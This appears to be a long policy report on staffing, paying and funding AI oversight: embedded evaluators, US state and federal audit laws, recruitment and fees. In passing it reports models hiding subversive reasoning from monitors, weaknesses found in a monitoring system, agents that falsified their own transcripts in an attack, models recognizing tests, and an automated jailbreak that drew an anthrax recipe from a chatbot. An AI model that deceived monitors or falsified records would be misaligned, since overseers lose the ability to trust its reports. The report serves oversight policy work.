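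Two people from METR and Redwood Research then spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Assuming 40-hour weeks, this test took 240 hours and the Anthropic test took 120. Apollo has roughly three to six times as many hours for its fourth claim. These tests are good evidence that a few people with the right access can find serious flaws quickly, but much weaker evidence that they could establish that no flaws remain.

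The fourth claim also affects how much to trust the results for the second and third. Finding no subversive reasoning in tests or internal use is reassuring only if monitors can reliably detect it. Otherwise, the models might just have hidden it well. Apollo plans to cover these three claims in one report and training incentives in another, so readers will be able to weigh the three together. Dividing the hours equally among the four claims may be a mistake, because extra work on detectability also makes the results for the second and third more useful.

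### Whether narrow claims answer the critics

Supporters of the pilots can fairly argue that Apollo Research does not need to read everything OpenAI produces. Apollo wants outside assessors either to examine training runs directly or to verify developers' claims about them. With a fixed set of claims to check, the team knows when it has finished, and outsiders can see which questions it has answered. Six people could not carry out an instruction to find anything dangerous at OpenAI, and their reports would be harder to compare from year to year.

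But narrow claims can leave out the most important risks. All four of Apollo's claims are about models that work against their developer. None covers whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, whether a thief could steal its weights, or whether OpenAI's managers would act on a warning. Other teams can cover these, and SecureBio is already reviewing chemical and biological risks at Anthropic, but each extra claim takes more hours to check. Checking a full safety case with 20 claims of similar difficulty would take 14,000 hours, or ten full-time staff for a year.

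The results will also become outdated. Apollo will examine specific models over agreed periods, and OpenAI may have trained a more capable model by the time the reports appear. If OpenAI trained four major models a year, as in the earlier hypothetical, repeating the whole assessment for each would take eight full-time staff. Later rounds should be faster because the team will already know the company's systems. But they may also be harder, because more capable models are better at recognizing tests.

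Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said some of her colleagues had spent the last few months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, but gave a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. So even months of deep access to one company left considerable uncertainty about one question. Anthropic also had METR remove some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Checking that analysis would require access to Anthropic and time to repeat the work.

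Krell, the security specialist who said six people can't audit a frontier AI company, told Global Security Mag that he has seen the same problem in security audits of large organizations. Two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, he said, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". His description fits the monitoring tests well, since small teams found real weaknesses in the parts they examined. The danger he describes comes mainly from readers who take a report on a few questions as approval of the whole company. Apollo's promise to list the questions it couldn't assess should reduce that danger, as long as people quoting the report mention those questions.

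A larger team wouldn't fix weaknesses in the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results reveal much about how a model behaves outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results become less dependable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents working together. Twice as many assessors could run more tests, but if the tests don't predict real behaviour, the results could be more precise without being more accurate. Some of the new money would be better spent improving the tests than putting more people inside companies.

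Dependence on the companies' consent is harder to fix. The agreements are voluntary, and the White House accord didn't change that. If Anthropic declined to continue with METR, the six would keep their salaries but lose most of their ability to oversee the company, because what they had learned about its internal systems would be of little use elsewhere. A donor considering a long-term grant for embedded work therefore has to rely on the developer's goodwill as well as on the evaluator. A longer agreement with a notice period would make it easier to hire people for the work.

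Viewed most favourably, the current teams are pilots. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, called Anthropic's decision to admit METR the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard. OpenAI describes its agreements as a first phase. Krell judges the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. On the figures above, OpenAI would need to host about eight full-time assessors to keep Apollo's four claims up to date for four models a year. Averaged over a year, the four-month pilot provides the equivalent of two.

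## Audits required by US law

METR and Apollo Research work inside AI companies at the companies' invitation, but from January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that neither California nor New York had such a requirement when Illinois enacted its law. California has since passed two laws on who may audit AI, New York is setting up an office to oversee developers, and a bill in Congress would create a national system of licensed verifiers.

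### The Illinois audit

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits of "large frontier developers" from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law is generally similar to those in California and New York. Under California's law, a developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the Illinois audit requirement should apply to only a few companies.

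The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other beyond the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. The limit on financial interests could prevent Accenture from auditing Anthropic, since the two companies run a joint business group. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but OpenAI says outside assessors of AI do not.

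The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including the full text of documents the developer has published with redactions, according to Wilson Sonsini. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, according to a guide by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says the audit covers compliance with all of the developer's obligations under the law, plus an assessment of its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes wording that limits the audit to the section on developers' safety frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes this narrower audit. The narrower reading is probably correct because DLA Piper quotes the statute directly. Under that reading, an auditor would not have to check whether the company reported its incidents or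 handled whistleblowers properly.

### California's auditors and New York's office

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set up the designation process, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It must also convene working groups on standards. The Illinois audits begin on the day of the agency's deadline, so the first Illinois auditors may have to start without California's standards.

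Neither California law appears to require a frontier developer to hire an auditor. An early version of SB 813 would have encouraged developers to get their models certified. If a customer sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the customer proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that provision, so California is preparing to approve auditors without creating much work for them. Illinois is creating work for auditors but seems to have no register of its own. Developers there could use California's register to find an auditor, but they are not required to.

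The best official estimate of the register's cost is from August 2025, when the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year. That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, which covered all AI audits required by state law, so frontier developers account for only part of it.

The same version set up a fund for the fees that auditors would pay to enrol. If fees had to cover $5 million a year and 50 auditors enrolled, each would pay $100,000. With 500 auditors, each would pay $10,000. A large accounting firm could afford either fee, but a small group of biosecurity specialists might not enrol at the higher one. The agency can avoid this by using general tax revenue, as the estimate allowed, but legislators can cut that funding in a bad budget year. An earlier version of SB 813 let the state charge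 verification organizations for its costs, but the official summary of the final law does not mention fees.

New York will charge large developers for oversight. Its RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the office must set up two reporting channels, including one that developers and the public can use to report serious safety incidents. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that large developers must file disclosure statements and pay a proportionate share of the office's costs, and that the office will publish annual reports from 2028.

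It is unclear how many people the office will employ. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Keeping one person on duty around the clock to read those reports, which the law doesn't require, would take more than six full-time staff working 1,400 hours a year each. If the office had ten staff costing $200,000 each a year and split the bill equally among five developers, each developer would pay $400,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that would count as large in California.

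### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a much more elaborate system in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and divides the larger developers into two groups.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
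| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside review | A compliance audit every year | The same audit, plus continuous assessment with a report at least every six months |
| Who carries it out | An auditor, who needs no licence | For the assessment, a verification organization with a federal licence |
| Main question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices good enough? |

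A company with a vague framework could easily pass the compliance audit, so answering the second question is much more valuable, but also much harder. The bill treats safeguards as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The verifier would therefore have to judge a model's benefits as well as its dangers, but the evaluations covered so far have examined only the dangers.

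To meet the deadlines, a verifier would also need to keep some staff free from the next client's assessment. After each report, the developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate. If the verifier learns something that invalidates an earlier conclusion, it must file a new report within seven days. It has 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk.

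The bill partly accounts for a possible shortage of verifiers. Very large developers wouldn't have to hire one until a year after the government licenses the first verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement". But a single firm with room for one client would be enough to start that year for every developer. Congress's audit office would also report each year on whether verifiers could meet demand.

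In September, Obernolte hoped the bill would get a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The current Congress ends in early January, so she will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the next one, where Democrats will have a majority.

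The rewrite also matters for Illinois because the July text would stop states from enforcing new obligations on developers in several areas, including outside audits. Trahan's outline would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she hasn't released the full text.

### What a thorough audit involves

These laws leave much room to decide how deep an audit goes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe that depth. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as using secure access to non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. At the first level, an auditor examines a system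 for a limited time. At the fourth, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

The Illinois audit looks closest to the first level, though an auditor could meet the legal requirement by checking paperwork without examining a model. The federal bill's continuous assessment would go further, but it wouldn't reach the fourth level unless verifiers could detect records that a company or its models had falsified. METR found falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry only on its third visit.

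Several people who wrote the paper come from organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that would get more work if audits became common. They also have some of the most relevant experience. Their interest is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but it doesn't make the levels less useful for comparing audits.

### Two layers of cost

The first cost is the audit itself. Suppose five developers each need one a year. Based on the earlier estimates, a quick audit might take 800 hours, the time needed to review a safety framework, and a thorough one might take 14,000, the time needed to check a safety case with 20 claims. At the assumed $500,000 a year per assessor, each hour costs about $357.

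| | Quick audit | Thorough audit |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per developer | 800 | 14,000 |
| Cost per developer | $290,000 | $5 million |
| Full-time staff for five developers | 3 | 50 |
| Cost for five developers | $1.4 million | $25 million |

These figures leave out computing, such as the $400,000 worth that OpenAI supplied for METR's Hugging Face inquiry. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) adds that the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An auditor that paid for its own computing could choose another company's model, but it would have to charge more. Adding $400,000 of computing would more than double the cost of a quick audit.

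The second cost is the public body that decides who may audit and acts when an audit is poor.

| Jurisdiction | Public body | Main work | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | State emergency management agency | Receiving developers' disclosure statements | A fee from developers |
| California | Government Operations Agency | Registering auditors and designating verification organizations | Tax revenue and auditors' fees, under the 2025 plan |
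| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Writing rules, receiving filings and enforcing the law | Charges on large developers |
| Federal bill | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Licensing verifiers and reviewing reports | Developers' fees for registration only |

California's public cost would be at least three times the cost of five quick audits, and at most two-fifths the cost of five thorough ones. The comparison is loose because the register covers many other kinds of AI audit. It still shows why a legislature might be tempted to require audits but not supervise them, since developers pay for the audits and the state normally pays for much of the supervision. The US regulator of company auditors avoids this problem by charging the companies whose accounts the auditors check.

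The federal bill has the widest gap between work and money. If five developers counted as very large, the Under Secretary would receive at least ten assessment reports and five compliance audits a year. They would also normally send 20 quarterly summaries a year of the risks from models they use internally, all of which the Under Secretary would have to review. The office would also license verifiers, settle disputes over redactions and write new rules. The registration fees may cover only the cost of registration, and the bill provides no money for the rest. The Great American AI Act, the June draft from which this bill grew, would have set aside $300 million over three years for CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

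The shortage would matter because almost nobody outside the Under Secretary's office could discipline a verifier. The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The main penalty for careless work is losing the licence, which only the Under Secretary can revoke. The protection from lawsuits could attract firms that would otherwise fear enormous damages, but it also makes the quality of their work depend heavily on an office with little assured funding.

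### How many auditors there are

The number of companies is fairly easy to estimate. The June draft also set its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies the draft would cover. Meta would presumably be the fifth. Other large technology companies could also be covered if they trained big enough models, and having ten developers would double the staff and costs above.

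The number of qualified auditors is much less certain, and California's register may provide the first official count. METR lists 25 technical staff. If Apollo Research, SecureBio, Transluce, Redwood Research, Goodfire and Faculty each had as many, the seven organizations would have 175 in total. Excluding Goodfire and Faculty as a precaution, because they may be too close to the developers they work with, leaves 125. If those 125 people could spend a quarter of their time on legally required audits, they would supply the equivalent of about 31 full-time staff.

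If these guesses are right, existing groups have ten times the capacity needed for five quick audits, but five thorough audits would take 1.6 times their capacity. Illinois can therefore find enough auditors for its law to function, but probably not enough for every audit to be thorough. The estimate counts only specialist groups, though some of the work, such as checking whether the right manager approved a release, is familiar to ordinary auditors.

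The federal bill would let accounting firms do much of this work. An auditor can show its competence partly through experience of "employing or contracting with" experts in frontier safety, so it wouldn't need a large permanent team. A licensed verifier could also subcontract parts of an assessment, as long as it remained responsible for the whole. These rules would increase the number of firms that can bid, but several of those firms might rely on the same few biologists.

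### Whether legal demand will produce good auditors

Supporters of these laws expect the supply of auditors to grow once developers have to buy audits. Fathom, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 813, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that improve their methods as they compete. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government. Growth in supply is plausible, since Illinois gave firms about 18 months' notice, and a firm that knows clients must buy an audit every year can hire and train people in advance.

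Competition may not work well with so few customers. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes his co-sponsor Scott Franklin as saying that the federal bill covers only a "handful of companies". If four audit firms served five developers, three of the firms would have only one client each. Those firms would have a strong reason to avoid upsetting their client, and the Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result wouldn't stop the client from hiring another firm the next year.

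Price competition could make this worse. A developer that only wants to comply can buy the quick audit for about a seventeenth of the price of the thorough one. Readers will see a redacted report either way and may not be able to tell how much work went into it. Auditors of England's local councils fell years behind, which suggests that requiring audits by law doesn't guarantee enough people to do them.

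As a partial remedy for superficial audits, the federal bill requires compliance audit reports to list the people involved, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed. It doesn't require the hours worked or the fee, though both would be simple to publish and would help readers spot a superficial audit. Verifiers can also lose their licences if a model they approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a fix. This gives them a reason to look for problems, but they could also protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would leave the Under Secretary's staff with more to read and less idea of what matters.

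Legal requirements will probably produce enough firms willing to sign audit reports by 2028. Their work is less certain to be thorough, because the developer chooses the auditor and, in Illinois, no public body seems to be responsible for checking the auditor's work. New rules could help, but uncertainty about them may delay hiring. A firm that trains staff for the Illinois audits in 2027 could find a year later that the most valuable work requires a federal licence and that its ties to AI companies disqualify it.

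## Hiring, keeping and equipping staff

Audit firms, regulators and testing institutes face a delay between getting money and having more staff at work. Each must create a post, set its pay, recruit someone, wait for any security clearance and train the new hire, and experienced staff may leave in the meantime.

### From a budget to a working evaluator

The EU AI Office is at an early stage of hiring for roughly 40 contract posts planned for 2027. Candidates had until September 8 to express interest, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which also describes the posts. Some recruits will be lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the office will gain fewer than 40 technical evaluators. Candidates may have to take a multiple-choice test and attend an interview, and passing the test doesn't guarantee a job. The Commission can delay or cancel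 the posts, depending on EU budget talks.

The European Commission opened an earlier hiring round in December 2024 and planned to interview candidates early in 2025 and have the first recruits start that spring. Even on schedule, recruits would start roughly three months after the advertisement at the earliest.

CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a faster way to hire. NIST advertised jobs on its agent security team under a special authority for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates", which lets it skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. But recruits may have to serve a one-year trial, and they lose their jobs at the end unless they receive written certification that keeping them advances the public interest. That risk might well deter people with secure jobs at AI companies.

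Nationality rules shrink the pool of candidates, whatever the salary. The AI Office's contract posts are open only to EU citizens who know two EU languages, and CAISI's research posts only to US citizens. The UK institute (AISI) can often hire people of any nationality, and the leader of its red team is American, but some of its most sensitive work is an exception. AISI's *Research Scientist*, a notice for a chemical and biological specialist, required a level of security clearance that the government largely restricts to UK nationals. This rule limits the institute's choice in a field where specialists are already scarce.

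Suppose each vacancy takes six months to fill, and each recruit works at half speed for the first three months. An overseer that gets money for 20 new posts in January will have 20 new people by July, but they will do only 7.5 person-years of work by the end of December.

Turnover then makes the loss permanent, because every departure starts the process again. Under the same assumptions, the long-run average is

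effective staff = approved posts × (months each person stays − 1.5) ÷ (months each person stays + 6)

The 1.5 is the work lost during training, and the 6 is the time the post stands empty. For an overseer with 40 approved posts, the results are:

| How long each person stays | Where that length comes from | Effective staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | First contract at the EU AI Office | 23 |
| 2 years | Minimum stay the UK institute has asked of recruits | 30 |
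| 4 years | Limit on extending a CAISI appointment without a new competition | 34 |
| 6 years | Longest total contract at the EU AI Office | 36 |

The AI Office's six-year limit therefore barely reduces its average capacity, as long as people stay that long. The larger danger is that recruits on one-year contracts leave early for more secure jobs. The limit also forces out the people who know the most. It covers contract work at any EU institution, according to the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), so a candidate who has already spent four years on such contracts elsewhere can work at the office for only two.

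### Advertised pay

Anthropic pays far more than the UK's AI Security Institute for similar work in London. It advertised £250,000 to £270,000 a year in February 2026, according to a job board's copy of *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026). The institute's *Misuse Red Team* notice, which closed in September, offered at most £145,000, or 58% of Anthropic's minimum. The jobs aren't identical, but both employers study AI control, which means keeping AI systems safe even if they are somewhat misaligned.

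The institute's salary ceiling is worth about $195,000. CAISI's is $197,200, according to NIST's job notice *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026). An earlier CAISI notice, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, let applicants choose to work in Washington or San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

The best available pay figures for the EU AI Office are older and cover legal and policy officers, who earned about €4,100 to €8,600 a month according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). The technology specialists the office now wants are in the same broad staff category, so they would probably earn similar amounts. Staff pay EU tax but no national income tax, so these salaries are worth more than they look.

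| Employer and work | Date of notice | Advertised pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, legal and policy officers | December 2024 | About €49,000–103,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, red team | Closed September 2026 | £65,000–145,000 |
| CAISI, agent security | February 2026 | $121,785–197,200 |
| Anthropic in London, alignment research | February 2026 | £250,000–270,000 |
| Anthropic in London, training engineer | March 2026 | £260,000–370,000 |

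The last row comes from Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026). The job it describes is less like an evaluator's, but it still matters for recruitment because a good evaluator may have the skills to do it.

Salaries alone understate the pay gap between AI developers and government. Stock made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs in the third quarter of 2026, and a government can't offer anything similar. Yet many people at the UK institute turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there, according to the New York Times. An overseer can therefore recruit some excellent people for far less than they could earn elsewhere, though this evidence doesn't show how many others turned the institute down or whether the next hundred recruits would accept the same terms.

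### Exemptions from civil-service pay

The UK institute already pays well above normal government rates. According to its notice, the red team's jobs are outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data staff, and the institute adds a "technical allowance" to the base salary. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which nearly doubles the pay. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base to a pension, or about £21,600 at that level.

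However, total pay at the institute's lowest level hasn't risen. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an apparently older notice for the institute, listed a base of £35,720 and a total of £65,000 to £75,000 for that level. The base has since risen to £39,850, but the institute reduced the allowance by the same amount.

NIST has its own pay system, which ties pay to performance. US financial regulators have gone further. Bank regulators such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation set their own pay scales, and in 2002 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the freedom to match them. About a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. This freedom stopped other regulators from outbidding the SEC, though it was never meant to raise SEC pay to Wall Street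 levels. An AI overseer with the same freedom would still pay less than developers, but the gap would be smaller.

Matching AI developers' salaries, if not their stock, might cost less than it seems. Suppose the UK institute has 100 technical staff who earn £100,000 on average. Raising the average to £250,000 would cost £15 million a year, before pensions and payroll taxes. If the institute's extra £120 million is spread over three years, the raises would take three-eighths of it. But the same £15 million a year could pay for 150 more people at the current average. An institute that can still find good candidates at £100,000 should hire them and reserve higher salaries for skills it can't get otherwise.

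### Staff who move between overseers and developers

Oversight bodies need staff who know how developers work, and most people who know this have worked for one. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became the UK institute's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he encourages other technical people to follow him into government. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Both can recognize an implausible answer from a developer much faster than a career civil servant could.

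The same ties create a risk of capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the companies it checks. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to be lenient with it. One who recently left Anthropic may feel loyal to former colleagues or still own shares in the company. Evaluators who leave to join a developer can also weaken the tests, since they know what the tests measure and where they are easy to pass.

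Selling shares deals with one of these problems, but it can mean forgoing gains that few specialists on a government salary could ignore. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to possibly $900 billion by May 2026. A $10,000 stake would have grown to about $2.25 million over that period, ignoring dilution by later investors.

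It is also a mistake to disqualify candidates for any past connection to a developer. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites Washington Post reporting that Collin Burns lost his job as CAISI's director because the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the post. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, so this was hardly a neutral application of conflict rules. Still, candidates from any developer now have reason to worry that selling their shares may not be enough.

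Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months, and the head of NIST has run the centre since. ABC News reports other departures without giving a number. At the UK institute, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont was still interim director in May 2026. A temporary leader can keep tests going but may find it harder to promise recruits what their jobs will be in two years.

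### Cooling-off rules

A cooling-off rule makes departing staff wait before they join a company they oversaw. In US banking, a senior examiner who has been responsible for a particular bank can't work for it for a year after leaving. EU institutions are more flexible. For two years, former staff must report new jobs, and the institution can forbid or restrict any that conflict with its interests.

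The UK government tried to manage a conflict of interest without a waiting period. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. On July 31, 2026, officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. They let him keep both roles on condition that he stayed out of decisions that could benefit the company and didn't use ARIA's information to help it, according to the science minister's letter to MPs (McDonald, 2026). Clifford's new job became public on September 2, and he decided to resign from ARIA four days later. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that MPs wanted to know how the government had cleared the conflict.

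ARIA doesn't inspect AI companies, so the case is only a partial guide, but it does show that recusal works poorly for someone at the top of an organization. A junior tester can hand one company's model to a colleague, but a chair who avoids every decision that might affect a leading AI developer will miss much of the agency's work on AI.

The relative cost of a waiting period for departing evaluators depends on how long they served. If the overseer pays them during a one-year wait, those who stayed two years receive three years' pay for two years' work, which raises the cost of their labour by half. For those who stayed six years, the increase is about a sixth. If the overseer doesn't pay, the evaluators bear the cost, and those planning a short stint in government are the most likely to decline the job.

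A ban on later employment that covers only the companies an evaluator personally examined is a sensible compromise. Someone who tested Anthropic's models could still work at a university or an evaluation organization such as METR. The compromise works less well for a small institute, where the same person may test every major developer's models and so be almost barred from working in the industry.

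### How strain shows in the work

Understaffing can be hard to see because overworked reviewers often keep publishing on time. They shorten reviews, rely more on documents the developer prepared, and postpone difficult cases. Experienced staff then leave, and those who remain have to cover their work while training replacements.

The SEC had many of these problems before Congress changed its pay rules. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the SEC had reviewed about 8% of company filings in 2000, down from about 21% in 1991. The SEC still received the filings and could still act on them, so someone looking only at its legal powers would have missed the decline in reviews.

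CAISI shows one early sign of strain. In December 2025 it was expanding to carry out seventeen assignments from the Trump administration, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. With about 30 staff, that is fewer than two people per assignment. The centre planned to hire, bring in guest researchers and work with nonprofits. Guest researchers can start sooner than permanent employees, but some will take what they learn back to another employer.

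Its lack of publications is much weaker evidence of strain, since the administration told it to stop publishing. More useful measures would be the hours staff spend on a typical review, how long unfinished cases have been open, and the share of reviewers with less than a year's experience. Overseers could also record how much of their evidence they gathered themselves and how much the developer selected.

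Political turmoil can drive staff out, just as overwork can. Time reported in 2025 that the Trump administration had pushed out AI specialists whom the previous administration had recruited. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed a White House AI office under President Biden, expected many others to hesitate to join the government as a result. Higher salaries would do little to reassure them.

### Computing power and access to models

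Evaluators also need computers and access to the models they test, and a shortage of either can leave a fully staffed team idle. The AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers use these facilities too, so their value, about 23 times the institute's annual budget, is a poor guide to how many computing hours the institute gets.

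Public computers are most useful for building tests, running the institute's own tools and studying models whose weights anyone can download. They can't run Claude or ChatGPT unless the developers provide the weights, so the institute still depends on the companies for access to those models.

The institute says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how top models are trained and created. The most likely explanation is that companies share some of their safety methods but withhold the details of training. A tester who lacks those details can find that a safeguard fails but will struggle to explain why.

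Private evaluators depend even more on developers. The $400,000 of free model use that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face inquiry would pay two of the UK institute's best-paid researchers for a year. An evaluator that budgets only for salaries could therefore have skilled staff but be unable to afford the model use their tests require. Developers have good reason to supply it free, because it costs them little and keeps their customers' data on their own systems. The arrangement would be safer if the agreement fixed a minimum allowance in advance, so that a developer couldn't cut it after an awkward finding.

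### What AI tools can take over

AI tools let a few people run far more tests than they could by hand. In one test that the New York Times watched, four experts at the UK institute asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

This saves the testers' time but not necessarily the biologists'. They still have to judge whether the recipe would work, because a model's answer can sound confident and be useless in a laboratory. If the tool breaks through safeguards ten times as often, the biologists may have ten times as many answers to check. People also have to judge what a failed attack means, since the model may be safe or the tool may have missed the right prompt.

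Tools that search transcripts save even more time, but their mistakes are harder to notice. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's first search captured only about 30% of the attack. That was one hurried search during an unusual incident, and a better tool could capture much more.

Suppose a more accurate tool searches 10,000 transcripts, ten of which contain serious misbehaviour. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, leaving reviewers about 209 transcripts to read. At half an hour each, this takes about 105 hours, compared with 5,000 for the whole set. Roughly 200 of the flags are false alarms, so a tired reviewer could easily start dismissing flags too quickly.

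The reviewers also need to look for what the tool missed. Reading 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts takes another 150 hours. If they find no serious misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that the tool missed it in no more than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts. But 1% is 98 transcripts, over ten times the number of real cases the tool found.

Planting known examples is a cheaper way to measure how much misbehaviour a tool misses. If reviewers hide 100 transcripts of known misbehaviour in the collection and the tool finds 90, its true detection rate for similar cases is probably between 82% and 95%. That estimate may not apply to other kinds of misbehaviour. Agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own transcripts, and a tool that passed every planted test could still fail to detect this. Reviewers would need to compare a sample of transcripts with separate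 computer logs, and the developer may be the only one who has them.

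## Who pays, and how the charge is set

An overseer can pay for staff and computing with legislative appropriations, industry levies, fees charged per hour or per case, direct payments from the audited company, or donations. Many working systems combine these. The US nuclear regulator, for example, gets its budget from Congress and then bills the industry for most of it.

| Route | Examples | Who can cut the money | Does it grow with the work? | Who gains influence |
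|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | Legislature or government | Only if politicians decide to raise it | The government of the day |
| Industry levy | US regulator of company auditors; EU fee on large platforms | Whoever approves the budget | Yes, if the law ties it to costs | Large payers, who can lobby or sue |
| Hourly or per-case fee | US nuclear licensing; US drug reviews | Whoever sets or caps the fee | Yes, for work the overseer can bill | Applicants who want quick decisions |
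| Direct payment | Illinois audits | The audited company | Only if the company agrees to buy more | The audited company |
| Philanthropy | METR | Donors | Only if donors agree to give more | Donors |

### Taxpayers and donors

An overseer funded by appropriations doesn't depend on the companies it checks for money, but its budget follows political attention more closely than caseload. CAISI's appropriation stayed flat for three years while the models it tests improved greatly. The government can also expect cooperation in return for funding, and an institute that is about to ask ministers for money has a reason not to embarrass them. Some public bodies avoid the annual vote. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its money from the Federal Reserve.

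Donors can move faster than a legislature, and they paid METR to develop its methods before any law required an audit. But they choose how much to give and which risks to fund, so biosecurity could be well staffed while nobody checks how a company secures its model weights. Donations suit research and pilot programs better than a permanent legal duty, which would remain even if the donor lost interest. Donations also relieve some of the world's most valuable companies of the cost of checking their own products.

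### Nuclear regulation by the hour

US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover about 100% of its budget through fees, apart from certain excluded activities. According to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), its budget was $971.5 million. The exclusions came to $152.6 million, which left about $819 million for the industry to pay.

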